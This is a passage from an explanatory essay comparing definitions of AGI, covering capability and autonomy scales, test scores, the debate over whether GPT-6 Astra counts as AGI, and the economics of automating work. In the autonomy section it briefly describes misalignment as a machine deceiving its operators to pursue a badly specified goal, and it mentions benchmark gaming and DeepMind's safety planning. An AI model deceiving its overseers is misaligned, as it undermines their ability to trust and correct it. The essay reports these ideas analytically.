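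The percentiles make some earlier disputes easier to state. Agüera y Arcas's definition falls at Emerging. Morris and colleagues put Legg's own earlier definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, at Competent, and OpenAI's at Virtuoso. The Virtuoso placement is debatable, because a company can replace a typical employee with a system that only matches one, and Morris and colleagues themselves expect widespread job displacement to begin around the Expert level. If "outperform humans" means outperforming the median worker, the charter's definition belongs lower on the scale.

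Percentiles also measure rank, not the size of a difference. Among experienced data-entry clerks, the 50th and 99th percentiles might be only a few keystrokes apart, so a system could jump two levels without anyone noticing. Among research mathematicians, the same percentiles might separate competent work from work that founds a new field.

Morris and colleagues didn't specify what share of tasks a system must perform to reach a level. They expected it to be very high but below 100%, since individual people also fail at many tasks. They didn't propose a test either, but argued that because nobody can list every task in advance, any test should be a "living benchmark" to which people keep adding tasks. With this approach, you can easily show that a system has not reached a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do well enough. To show that it has reached a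 level, you need many successes and have to trust that the remaining failures are too rare to matter.

A system's performance in practice may also fall short of its rating. DALL-E 2 drew better than most people can, apart from its trouble with hands and lettering, but many users couldn't write prompts that got good pictures out of it. Morris and colleagues thought that, though they rated it Expert, it might be only Competent in use.

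### Learning as one of the abilities

Morris and colleagues' scale judges capabilities and ignores processes, but it still includes learning. They count learning new skills, along with knowing when to ask for help, among the "metacognitive" abilities (abilities to manage one's own thinking), which they call key prerequisites for generality. They cite Chollet and give a similar reason, that developers can't prepare a system in advance for every use people will find for it. They add that a system able to learn new skills may move up the levels faster.

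This brings the two conceptions closer, but they still differ on how much practice a system may have. Suppose a system needs a million worked examples to master a new tax rule that a person learns from two pages. Morris and colleagues set no limit on examples, so the system would still show the capability to learn, but Chollet would give it a very poor score. A practical test of learning would have to limit practice, which would add a minimum standard of learning efficiency to a performance definition.

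A system may not have to pass the learning tests, because a rating requires success on only most tasks. One with enormous stored skill might reach Competent while learning badly. Morris and colleagues leave open whether a rating should require certain tasks, such as metacognitive ones. They describe metacognitive abilities as prerequisites, which suggests they would say yes. Such a requirement would matter a great deal for a data-hungry system, which could otherwise make up for poor learning by already knowing almost everything.

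### A separate scale for autonomy

OpenAI's charter includes autonomy in its definition of AGI. "Levels of AGI", by Morris and colleagues, rates autonomy on a separate scale, because people decide how much independence to give a system and may choose less than it could handle.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Ability that makes it likely | Examples of new risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | A person does everything | None | Those we already have |
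| 1, Tool | A person controls the task and automates routine parts | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
| 2, Consultant | AI does substantial work when a person asks | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Excessive trust, radicalization, targeted manipulation |
| 3, Collaborator | People and AI set goals and share tasks as equals | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | Emotional attachment to AI, rapid social change |
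| 4, Expert | AI leads, while people guide it or do parts of the work | Expert AGI | Mass job displacement, loss of a sense of human purpose |
| 5, Agent | AI works on its own | Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment, concentration of power |

Misalignment here means a system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Morris and colleagues give the example of a machine that outperforms its operators on a broad range of tasks and deceives them to reach a badly specified goal. They expect the most extreme risks mainly from Virtuoso AGI and superintelligence. Below the Expert level, they expect harm to come more often from what people do with AI, by accident or on purpose.

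Greater ability makes a level of autonomy workable, but people can still decline it. Even with fully self-driving cars, a learner would have to drive to learn, and a driver might want to take over in weather that the car's sensors can't handle. People can also hand over more control than the table recommends. Companies have given AI agents long tasks before anyone has certified a system as Virtuoso AGI, so the risks in the table's bottom row could arise before Virtuoso AGI does.

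Progress up the scale can also reduce some risks. An Expert AGI should make fewer mistakes from lack of skill than an Emerging one. But people will probably trust the better system with more, which could offset the benefit.

Morris and colleagues also considered whether a test of AGI should include dangerous abilities, such as deception or advanced biochemistry. They leaned towards including them, in sealed test environments, because most of these skills also have good uses. They worried that a published test would give malicious developers something to train on.

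### How DeepMind uses the 99th percentile

In April 2025 DeepMind used one of the levels as a planning assumption. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out how the company intends to prevent AI from causing harm severe enough to significantly damage humanity. They designed the plan for Level 4, which they call "Exceptional AGI" instead of "Virtuoso". A system at this level matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

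Because of this choice, the plan covers chatbots, agents, reasoning, newly learned concepts and some ways in which AI might improve itself. It leaves for later the new risks of superintelligence and the possibility that a system's goals drift over time. Shah and colleagues were very unsure when such systems would arrive but thought they could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they favoured protections that developers could add quickly to existing methods.

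They didn't assume that the system would learn efficiently. They restricted the plan to abilities that foundation models, the large models behind today's chatbots, acquire through gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights a little at a time in response to errors. Chollet criticizes this method, which needs a lot of data. They also didn't treat human ability as a ceiling. They argue that a system with only human abilities could produce results beyond anything people achieve, because its owners could run it at much greater scale and speed.

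Level 4 also limits how far ahead DeepMind plans. Shah and colleagues assume that AI abilities will grow without sudden leaps as developers put in more computing power and research, though progress might become very fast in calendar time. On that assumption, DeepMind can prepare for the next few steps, test its protections along the way and postpone plans for far stronger systems. If a system could jump from well below Level 4 to far above it, the 99th percentile would be a poor place to draw the line.

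DeepMind's plan concentrates on misuse, where a person directs the system to cause harm, and misalignment. It sets aside accidents, as well as harms that arise when many people and systems interact. A general rating is of limited use for judging misuse, since a system may be excellent at one dangerous task and mediocre at other tasks. DeepMind therefore also tests models for specific dangerous capabilities.

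### Ten abilities, ten per cent each

Morris and colleagues left the list of tasks to others. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues took their list from psychology. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their coauthors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models.

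Hendrycks and colleagues break this down using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which descends partly from Cattell's distinction between fluid and crystallized intelligence. Over about a century, psychologists gave people many mental tests and used statistics to find which results went together. The theory arranges the resulting abilities in a hierarchy, and most major IQ tests now follow it. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, adapted the kinds of test that psychologists use for each, and gave each ability 10% of the total score, with 100% meaning AGI.

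| Ability (10% each) | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information in mind | 2% | 4% |
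| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

These scores date from October 2025, and OpenAI has released stronger models since. The variation between abilities is more informative than the totals. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. It could use a fact mentioned earlier in a conversation, but it didn't retain what it learned the way an employee does after a first week at work.

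Hendrycks and colleagues call workarounds for such gaps "capability contortions". For example, a developer can paste an entire project into the model's working memory every time, so that the model doesn't need to remember it. They argue that this is expensive, breaks down on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context, and makes systems look more general than they are. Someone who judges capabilities and not processes could fairly reply that an employer has no reason to object if rereading the project gives the same result as remembering it. Testing systems on work that lasts for weeks could settle the matter.

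Adding up the scores can also hide a severe weakness, as the paper acknowledges. A system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would still behave like someone with amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore proposes a score that penalizes severe weaknesses more heavily, using a formula with an adjustable exponent to combine the abilities. With the power mean, a standard formula of this kind, an exponent of 1 gives the ordinary average, so GPT-5 keeps its 57%. At 0.5 its score falls to about 49%, and as the exponent approaches zero, so does the score, because GPT-5 scores zero on one ability. The evidence about the model is the same in each case, so the headline number depends partly on how heavily the evaluator chooses to penalize a missing ability.

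*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, rates this approach highly for its tested foundations and for specifying which people it compares machines with. It also notes that Hendrycks and colleagues don't state whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted, and that their definition excludes the ability to act independently. A system could therefore score 100% without being "highly autonomous", as the charter requires.

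Learning appears on the list twice, as on-the-spot reasoning (which includes puzzles like ARC-AGI's) and as memory storage. Together they make up 20% of the total score. Hendrycks and colleagues go further than Morris and colleagues in requiring learning, because a system can't reach 100% without doing well on both, though it could reach 80% without either.

### Is paid work a guide to generality?

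Hendrycks and colleagues, who also judge AI by what it can do, raise the strongest objection to the economic-work definition. They point out that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. This argument is decisive against the reported profit trigger, since a narrow product could in principle earn $100 billion. It is weaker against the charter, because an iPhone doesn't outperform people at most jobs.

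The charter's definition is more vulnerable to the case of the thousands of specialized programs. Together they could do most paid work, but none of them could do a job invented tomorrow. Someone interested in general intelligence would want to know whether a system could do new jobs, and the share of existing work it can do doesn't measure that.

Judging by pay also leaves out abilities that most people would include in intelligence. Morris and colleagues mention artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, though they concede that the market may capture some of this indirectly, when creativity sells books or an understanding of people helps someone run a company. But whether an activity counts can also depend on who does it. Looking after a toddler counts as economically valuable work when a nanny does it, but a parent who does it just as well at home earns nothing.

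The defence is that the objection concerns intelligence, whereas OpenAI was writing about effects on humanity. Paid work is the right thing to examine when asking whether people will lose their jobs, and tests of models on real jobs are more relevant than tests of memory. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this, describing their score as a measure of human-level AI and not a direct predictor of automation. For the economic question, they separately define "Replacement AI", which does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Definitions of "transformative AI" go further and depend only on the size of the effect on society.

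Definitions of AGI based on economically valuable work are a worse guide to danger than to unemployment. Hendrycks and colleagues separately define "Pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce a new pathogen able to cause a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which could run sophisticated attacks on power grids or financial systems, and they note that such systems could arrive before AGI. Almost nobody is paid to design pandemics, so a system could acquire that ability without getting noticeably closer to doing most economically valuable work.

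## Did GPT-6 Astra count as AGI under either conception?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". ARC Prize had just recorded a near-perfect score for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of unfamiliar games, but declined to call the model AGI.

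### What Brockman and Huang claimed

Brockman was more cautious than his slogan suggests. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he told reporters that people might come to see Astra as the arrival of AGI, and he left users to decide whether it qualified. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there". The technology writer M.G. Siegler reports that when someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

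Fortune (2026) reports that Brockman linked the new era to computer use, the ability to work in ordinary software through the screen as a person does. He came closest to giving a criterion for AGI in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he asked for a system that "can learn from you" and adapt to your needs. He considered it a detail whether the system keeps its memories in the network's weights or in a written scratchpad. Brockman's idea of AGI therefore includes learning, as Levels of AGI does, but it sets no limit on how much practice the system had before you started using it.

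Other OpenAI leaders gave different answers. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese essay on why people still won't call GPT-6 AGI, reports that Sam Altman had said about a week earlier that OpenAI wasn't quite there. He expected an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. At about the same time, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, estimated that the company was 80% of the way there.

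Huang didn't define AGI in his post. He had also declared its arrival in March, on Lex Fridman's podcast, but in answer to a specific question. Fortune (2026) reports that Fridman asked when AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang said it already could, and added that Fridman "didn't say forever". A company can succeed briefly on one good idea, so that test requires far fewer abilities than most definitions of AGI.

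TechSpot (2026) thought Huang sounded like a man selling chips on both occasions. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns on the same day as Huang's September post. Huang's commercial interest is a good reason to give his opinion little weight, but it isn't evidence for or against Astra being AGI.

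### One model, two scores

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. Its standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model has to decide which notes to carry forward as it plays. The "Provider Adapter" adds the two settings that OpenAI had argued for in July, which preserve the model's reasoning and condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each amount of reasoning the testers allowed:

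| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The adapter mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning set to "none" than in the standard harness at maximum effort. The best adapter run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 in the standard harness.

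The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that an assembled system earned the 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model. But it notes that any developer can use the same features, so a customer could assemble the same system. It matters more whether the harness contains help with the games. ARC Prize had good reason to suspect this of the Duke University harness, but the adapter is general and only stops the model from losing track of its own thinking.

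The 99.9% score is probably the fairer measure of how well Astra learns a new game, while the 62.7% score is better for comparing companies' models under equal conditions. ARC Prize will publish both, but it believes a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness, a requirement Astra did not meet.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still an eightfold rise. OpenAI's own scorecard, quoted in kibae's forum thread *GPT-6 Astra*, estimates that Sol would have scored about 30% with retained reasoning. The Next Web reports that an Nvidia harness took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. Some of what looked in July like an inability to learn therefore came from models being unable to remember.

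### Fewer moves than people

ARC Prize set the human baseline for each level by testing about 500 members of the public. In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels and averaged 51.7% fewer per level.

This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected models to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could finish the games. It found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. Judging by its notes, Astra turned each game into a few logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state of play. One line might list, in order, which coloured parts to lengthen or shorten. On OpenAI's launch page, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize praised "how efficiently it learns" to solve new environments. According to Semafor, Chollet had said in the spring, when the best models were scoring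 below 1%, that rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI.

ARC Prize still had a consistent reason not to call Astra AGI. Its definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire, but ARC-AGI-3 tests only one kind, learning games that have fixed rules and a definite goal. Much of what people learn has neither. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

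The action count also excludes everything before the first move. OpenAI trained Astra in its largest run so far, on more than 100,000 specialized chips. Under Chollet's 2019 formula, any relevant knowledge Astra gained there would count against it, and Joscha Bach's complaint about models that take in the entire Internet still applies. So Astra can learn very inefficiently during training and still learn more efficiently than most people during a game. According to Huxiu's essay, Astra also discards its shorthand after each game, whereas a person can reuse a good notation.

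Astra was also expensive to run, even though it was efficient in its moves. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they completed. Astra's best run cost $18,817, enough to pay people to complete more than 1,000 games.

### How much work could it do?

The AGI Society, which runs an academic conference on AGI, compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed. The Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), dated 10 September, found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition or a standard of evidence, and stated that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". For Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, it could cite evidence only from earlier GPT models. Nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other proposed abilities.

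The comparison also collects scores that OpenAI reported for Astra:

| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0, tasks in desktop software | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, tasks at a computer's command line | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% |

These numbers can't place Astra on the Levels of AGI scale, because they give the share of tasks it completed, and the scale compares a system with skilled adults. They don't show how a person would do on AutomationBench, who might score 95% or 20%. Astra is certainly at least Emerging AGI, since Morris and colleagues gave ChatGPT that rating in 2023. To be rated Competent, it would have to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, which is plausible but not established by these results. The results are even weaker evidence that Astra outperforms people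 at most paid work, since they sample a few kinds of computer task and are of little use for judging whole occupations.

Reliability also matters more in a job than in a test. Suppose a clerk's morning consists of five tasks like those in OSWorld, and Astra's failures are independent. At 72.6% per task, Astra would complete all five about 20% of the time (0.726⁵). That might still be useful if someone can spot failures quickly, but not if finding them takes as long as doing the work.

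The best evidence for the range of work Astra can do comes from people who had early access. Huxiu cites Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, who said Astra could keep working on a single project for days. In one case it built a website with a walk-through Library of Alexandria, including readable scrolls and rival accounts of the library's decline. This took programming, historical research and design, which different people usually do. But Huxiu warns that almost all the favourable examples came from early testers or OpenAI's partners, and that OpenAI had edited its demonstrations, one of which shows 2 minutes 54 seconds of work in 15 seconds.

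Astra did less well in independent testing. According to The Next Web, the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis gave it the same score as Sol on its general index, five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and released a harder version of the index the next day. Astra beat Sol by about 80 Elo points on long knowledge work but trailed it by about the same amount on a set of tasks weighted by economic value. Under the usual Elo formula, a model 80 points behind would win about 39% of head-to-head comparisons. A newer model can therefore be much better than its predecessor at learning games but slightly worse at some paid work.

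The AGI Society also separates Astra's abilities from OpenAI's. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI published a proposed proof for a famous open problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A stronger internal model had written the proof, and Astra helped to formalize and check it. OpenAI's charter uses the plural "systems", so OpenAI could argue that both models count towards its definition, but Brockman and Huang were talking about Astra.

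### Marcus and the moving goalposts

Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus pointed to ten tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage about AI progress. The two had treated success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality.

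Forrester, a consultancy, accepts that Huang's post sounded like marketing but accuses Marcus of changing his standard for AGI. Marcus had helped to write *A Definition of AGI*, which requires the mental abilities of a well-educated adult, and several of the ten tasks seem to Forrester closer to tests of superintelligence. The criticism is fair, since few well-educated adults could pass a test meant for exceptional ones. But it doesn't support Huang's claim, because Marcus's earlier definition is demanding too, and GPT-5 fell well short of it in 2025. Scoring Astra on the ten abilities in that definition would be a fairer test than the bet.

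Earlier in 2026, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had argued more broadly in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that claims of AGI confuse high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 weakens this objection because the games test whether a system can cope with something unfamiliar. But it doesn't remove the objection, because all the games share a format that developers can study and imitate.

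### Which ability gets the credit?

Other models soon caught up with Astra. By 20 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The same page gives GPT-6 99.95%, so its figures can't all come from the standard harness. A perfect score didn't guarantee a more useful model. In December, the blogger thezvi concluded in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent but had taken "steps back on many forms of usefulness", and he kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most things. That is one person's experience, but it matches the mixed results from Artificial Analysis.

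Large language models used to be the obvious example of broad skill with poor learning. The leading ones no longer fit that description, at least when you count only what they learn during a task, and this makes their effects harder to interpret. If Astra took over a bookkeeper's job, you couldn't tell from its success alone whether its training had covered almost everything a bookkeeper needs to know or whether it could quickly work out one firm's peculiar filing system.

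Smaller models may be more informative. In October, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3, and Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, later scored 96.5% and 2.55%. If models like these could do nearly as much paid work as Astra, that would be good evidence that such work depends mostly on stored skill. If they couldn't, the result would be ambiguous, because they probably also know less than Astra. A better-controlled experiment would give Astra the same long jobs in both harnesses. Its stored skill would be the same in each, so any difference would come from how well it can retain what it learns during a job.

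## Could a data-hungry system automate most work?

A system that needs a thousand times as much practice as a person can still do a job more cheaply, because it only has to learn the job once. Every new bookkeeper has to learn bookkeeping, but a developer who has trained one model to keep books can sell copies to every company that wants one. This spreads the one-time cost of training over all the copies, which economists call amortization.

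The argument works well for jobs that many people do in the same way, but badly for jobs that are rare, local or quick to change. People who disagree about automation mostly disagree about how much work is of the second kind.

### Paying once

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a person needs 500 hours to learn a job and each hour costs the employer $40. Training one worker costs $20,000. If a model needs 1,000 times as much practice, or 500,000 hours, training it at the same hourly rate costs $20 million, but the developer pays that only once.

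Training 1,000 people also costs $20 million, so the model breaks even at 1,000 workers. Its training costs $200 per worker if it replaces 100,000 people, but $400,000 per worker if it replaces 50. Even if ten of the 50 leave every year and their replacements need training, the employer will take 95 years to train 1,000 people.

Now suppose the job changes every year, and an experienced worker catches up in 50 hours, which costs $2,000. The result depends on whether the model can build on its earlier training or has to be trained from scratch.

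| Case | Training people | Training the model |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 workers, stable job | $2 billion | $20 million |
| 1,000 workers, stable job | $20 million | $20 million |
| 50 workers, stable job | $1 million | $20 million |
| 1,000 workers, yearly change, model starts again | $2 million a year | $20 million a year |
| 1,000 workers, yearly change, model builds on old skill | $2 million a year | $2 million a year |

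If the model has to learn from scratch each year, it needs 10,000 workers to break even. If it needs 1,000 times a person's practice only for the part of the work that changed, it still breaks even at 1,000 workers.

In the stable cases, the break-even number of workers is the model's practice disadvantage (here 1,000) multiplied by the price of an hour of its practice relative to an hour of a person's (here 1). Simulated practice can be much cheaper than a person's time, and at 40 cents an hour the model would break even at ten workers. Learning efficiency therefore still matters, because it helps determine how small a job is worth automating.

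The example leaves out wages, which usually matter more than training. A worker paid $40 an hour for 2,000 hours a year costs $80,000. If a copy of the model could do the same work for $30,000 a year in computing costs (also invented), replacing the 50-person team would save $2.5 million a year. That would repay the training in about eight years, provided the job stayed the same for that long. But if running the model cost more than the wages, adding copies would not help, because the developer or customer pays running costs for every use. Epoch AI, a research institute, argues that running costs may not remain an obstacle, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls rapidly.

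### What Chollet conceded about jobs

In the 2024 interview *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Chollet on whether automating most jobs requires AGI. He asked when, on an ordinary day, a programmer at Google does something that couldn't come from fetching a stored template. Chollet replied that everyone's day is full of things they haven't prepared for, and that a boss would notice if a language model were doing the job, "probably on the first day". He gave the example of a self-driving car that works in the Bay Area. He thought it would fail in New York, or in London, where people drive on the left, until its developer trained it there.

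Patel then posed a harder case, in which developers record the screens of all remote workers and train a model on the skills shown. The model does the work, the workers lose their jobs, and AI generates trillions of dollars of economic activity. Patel asked whether this would still be memorization. Chollet said it could be, because "with memorization you can automate almost anything as long as it's a static distribution", meaning that the situations that come up in the job keep following the same pattern. Patel asked whether most jobs are like that, and Chollet said "Potentially". But he insisted that automation is different from intelligence, which you need "the moment you have to deal with change, novelty, and uncertainty".

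He explained the difference with a strategy game in which fog covers part of the map. A player who could see the whole map, and knew it would never change, could memorize the best route between any two points. He argued that nobody can do that with life, because nobody knows what will happen next.

Chollet accepted that a system without intelligence in his sense might automate many jobs. His remaining objection, that the world changes, is weaker than it sounds, because a job only has to stay the same between rounds of training. If a developer retrains its model every three months, rules that change once a year are close to fixed. One of the writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress, took this further in a reply to an essay by Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast site (2025). He described developers adding a new round of training every week, and eventually every day, with more and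 more of the data coming from real work. A system updated this way could learn very little from each example and still keep up, as long as enough copies of it encountered the change.

A data-hungry system would do worse with sudden changes. When a new customs rule takes effect, there are no worked examples to train on, so a system that can't learn the rule from the notice announcing it will make mistakes until examples accumulate.

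Chollet's self-driving example also supports the other side. Even if he was right that a car needs new training for every city, a large city has enough passengers to pay for that training. A company that went from one large city to the next could therefore do much of the world's driving with cars that never got good at unfamiliar places, though it would probably never reach the villages.

He also argued that the space of possible tasks is infinite, so a system trained on millions of them has seen "zero percent" of it. This is true of all possible tasks, but jobs aren't a random sample of those. Employers write procedures and standard forms so that work repeats and ordinary people can learn it. Patel also pointed out that a situation can be new to a person but not to a model that has seen far more.

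### The long tail

Work also varies from one place to another. Many tasks, known as the long tail, are rare, local or changing, so each offers little data. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, an essay by Patel that Grilo (2026) reposted, gives an example from a dinner. A biologist there said that her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that developers could easily train a model for it.

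Patel didn't dispute that a data-hungry system could learn a laboratory's tasks. He argued that building one training process for the way that laboratory prepares its slides, then another for its next small task, would cost more than it saved. People are valuable, he argued, because nobody has to build a training process for each task they do.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a bookkeeper needs 500 hours to learn the trade and 100 more to learn one company's habits, such as which supplier always sends its invoices twice. The model still needs 1,000 times as much practice. Learning the trade costs $20 million, or $20 for each of the million bookkeepers who share it. Learning the company's habits costs $4 million, or about $1.3 million per bookkeeper if the company has three. A person learns the same habits for $4,000.

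Some jobs consist almost entirely of following a script, so Patel's conclusion that developers can't automate "even a single job by just baking in some predefined set of skills" is too strong. He also suspects that if a million copies of an AI consultant were learning from their work, the last copy would see little of importance that the others had missed. If so, a developer could eventually cover the rare situations that matter in consulting, which also weakens his conclusion.

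A reader replying on the Dwarkesh Podcast site agreed about consulting but expected that in AI research and physical jobs even the billionth copy would come across something important. These remarks concern lessons that carry over from one client or laboratory to the next, which may run out. But each new client brings new facts that someone has to learn.

### Learning on the job

One way to deal with local knowledge is for the model to learn it on the job, as a new employee does. Researchers call this continual learning. In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel named its absence as the main reason companies weren't getting ordinary human labour out of language models. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy up transcripts and pick out good clips, and rated their work five out of ten. A new human editor might do no better at first, but would notice what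 the audience likes and improve over months, whereas the models did not improve with experience.

Patel compared working with models to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after their first mistake and writing instructions for the next one. No student would learn to play from the instructions. Models did learn within a session. When Patel rewrote their bad paragraphs, their next suggestions were better, but they lost that understanding when the session ended.

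Trenton Bricken, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, said that even if AI progress stalled, we should expect white-collar tasks to be automated within five years because data on them is so valuable and easy to collect. This is the amortization argument applied to a whole class of jobs. In response, Patel estimated that if progress stopped at that point, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. The two could agree on which tasks AI can do and still disagree about employment, because Patel thinks a system that does many of a job's tasks somewhat satisfactorily still can't hold the job.

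The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of the essay but thought Patel had overstated how deep the gap was. He argued that people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that models can do this too. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, he said, but they are improving at both. He expected developers to make up for inefficient learning with extra data and computing power, partly through what he called "learn once deploy many" strategies. He also suspected that modest extra training would solve Patel's podcast problems, and that no company had yet made such training easy to use.

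Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He conceded that models learn less efficiently than people and called this "a genuine puzzle", but guessed that "it probably doesn't matter".

Amodei thought two things together "may just be enough" for AI that could do the work of a country of geniuses, though he said he didn't know for sure. The first is the knowledge a model gains in training, which is far broader than any person's, even though the model learns inefficiently. The second is the context window, the text a model can take into account at once, which he described as a somewhat weaker and shorter-term version of learning on the job. A model can take in a million words at a time, which a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 67 hours to read.

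Amodei's best example was software, where a new engineer may need six months to understand a company's code but a model can read it before starting work. He said that unfamiliarity with the code wasn't among the main complaints he heard about Anthropic's coding agent. Patel replied that code is unusual because it already serves as a written memory, and he didn't know how many other jobs had one. Asked about a video editor, Amodei said a model could study Patel's past interviews and edit history, read viewers' comments, and ask Patel and his staff questions. That might work for Patel's show, which has a long public record. It would work less well for a sales manager whose knowledge of clients comes from unrecorded phone calls.

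Rereading material this way also adds to running costs, whereas the cost of training spreads over every copy. Patel thought six months of experience might take 10 million or even 100 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and noted that people report worse results when contexts get very long. Amodei called this an engineering problem. He also saw a good chance that developers would solve continual learning itself within a year or two. Patel, in 2025, gave even odds of a system that learned as well as an employee by 2032.

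Neither man has strong evidence. Amodei sells the product he was describing, and Patel relied heavily on his own experience with one kind of work. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 slightly support Amodei's view, because they show that a model can do much better at an unfamiliar task when it keeps its notes. But a game lasts hours at most, while the employee Patel has in mind improves over half a year.

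### What practice costs to buy

Developers can also buy practice for their models on particular jobs. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the better scores. The attempts take place in an environment, such as a copy of Excel or of a travel website. For example, the model might have to summarize raw sales data by region, and the grader would compare its summary with a reference answer.

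In a newsletter published by Epoch AI, Barber and Denain reported what 18 people at AI laboratories and environment companies had told them about this market. They expected it to look quite different within a year, so the prices are only a rough guide:

| Purchase | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
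| Typical contract | Six or seven figures a quarter |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the ordinary price |

SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind the website figure, reported that OpenAI bought hundreds of these copies to train its ChatGPT Agent, and that developers reuse them for later models. Developers therefore spread the cost over generations of models as well as over customers. When a seller doesn't grant exclusive rights, several laboratories also share the cost.

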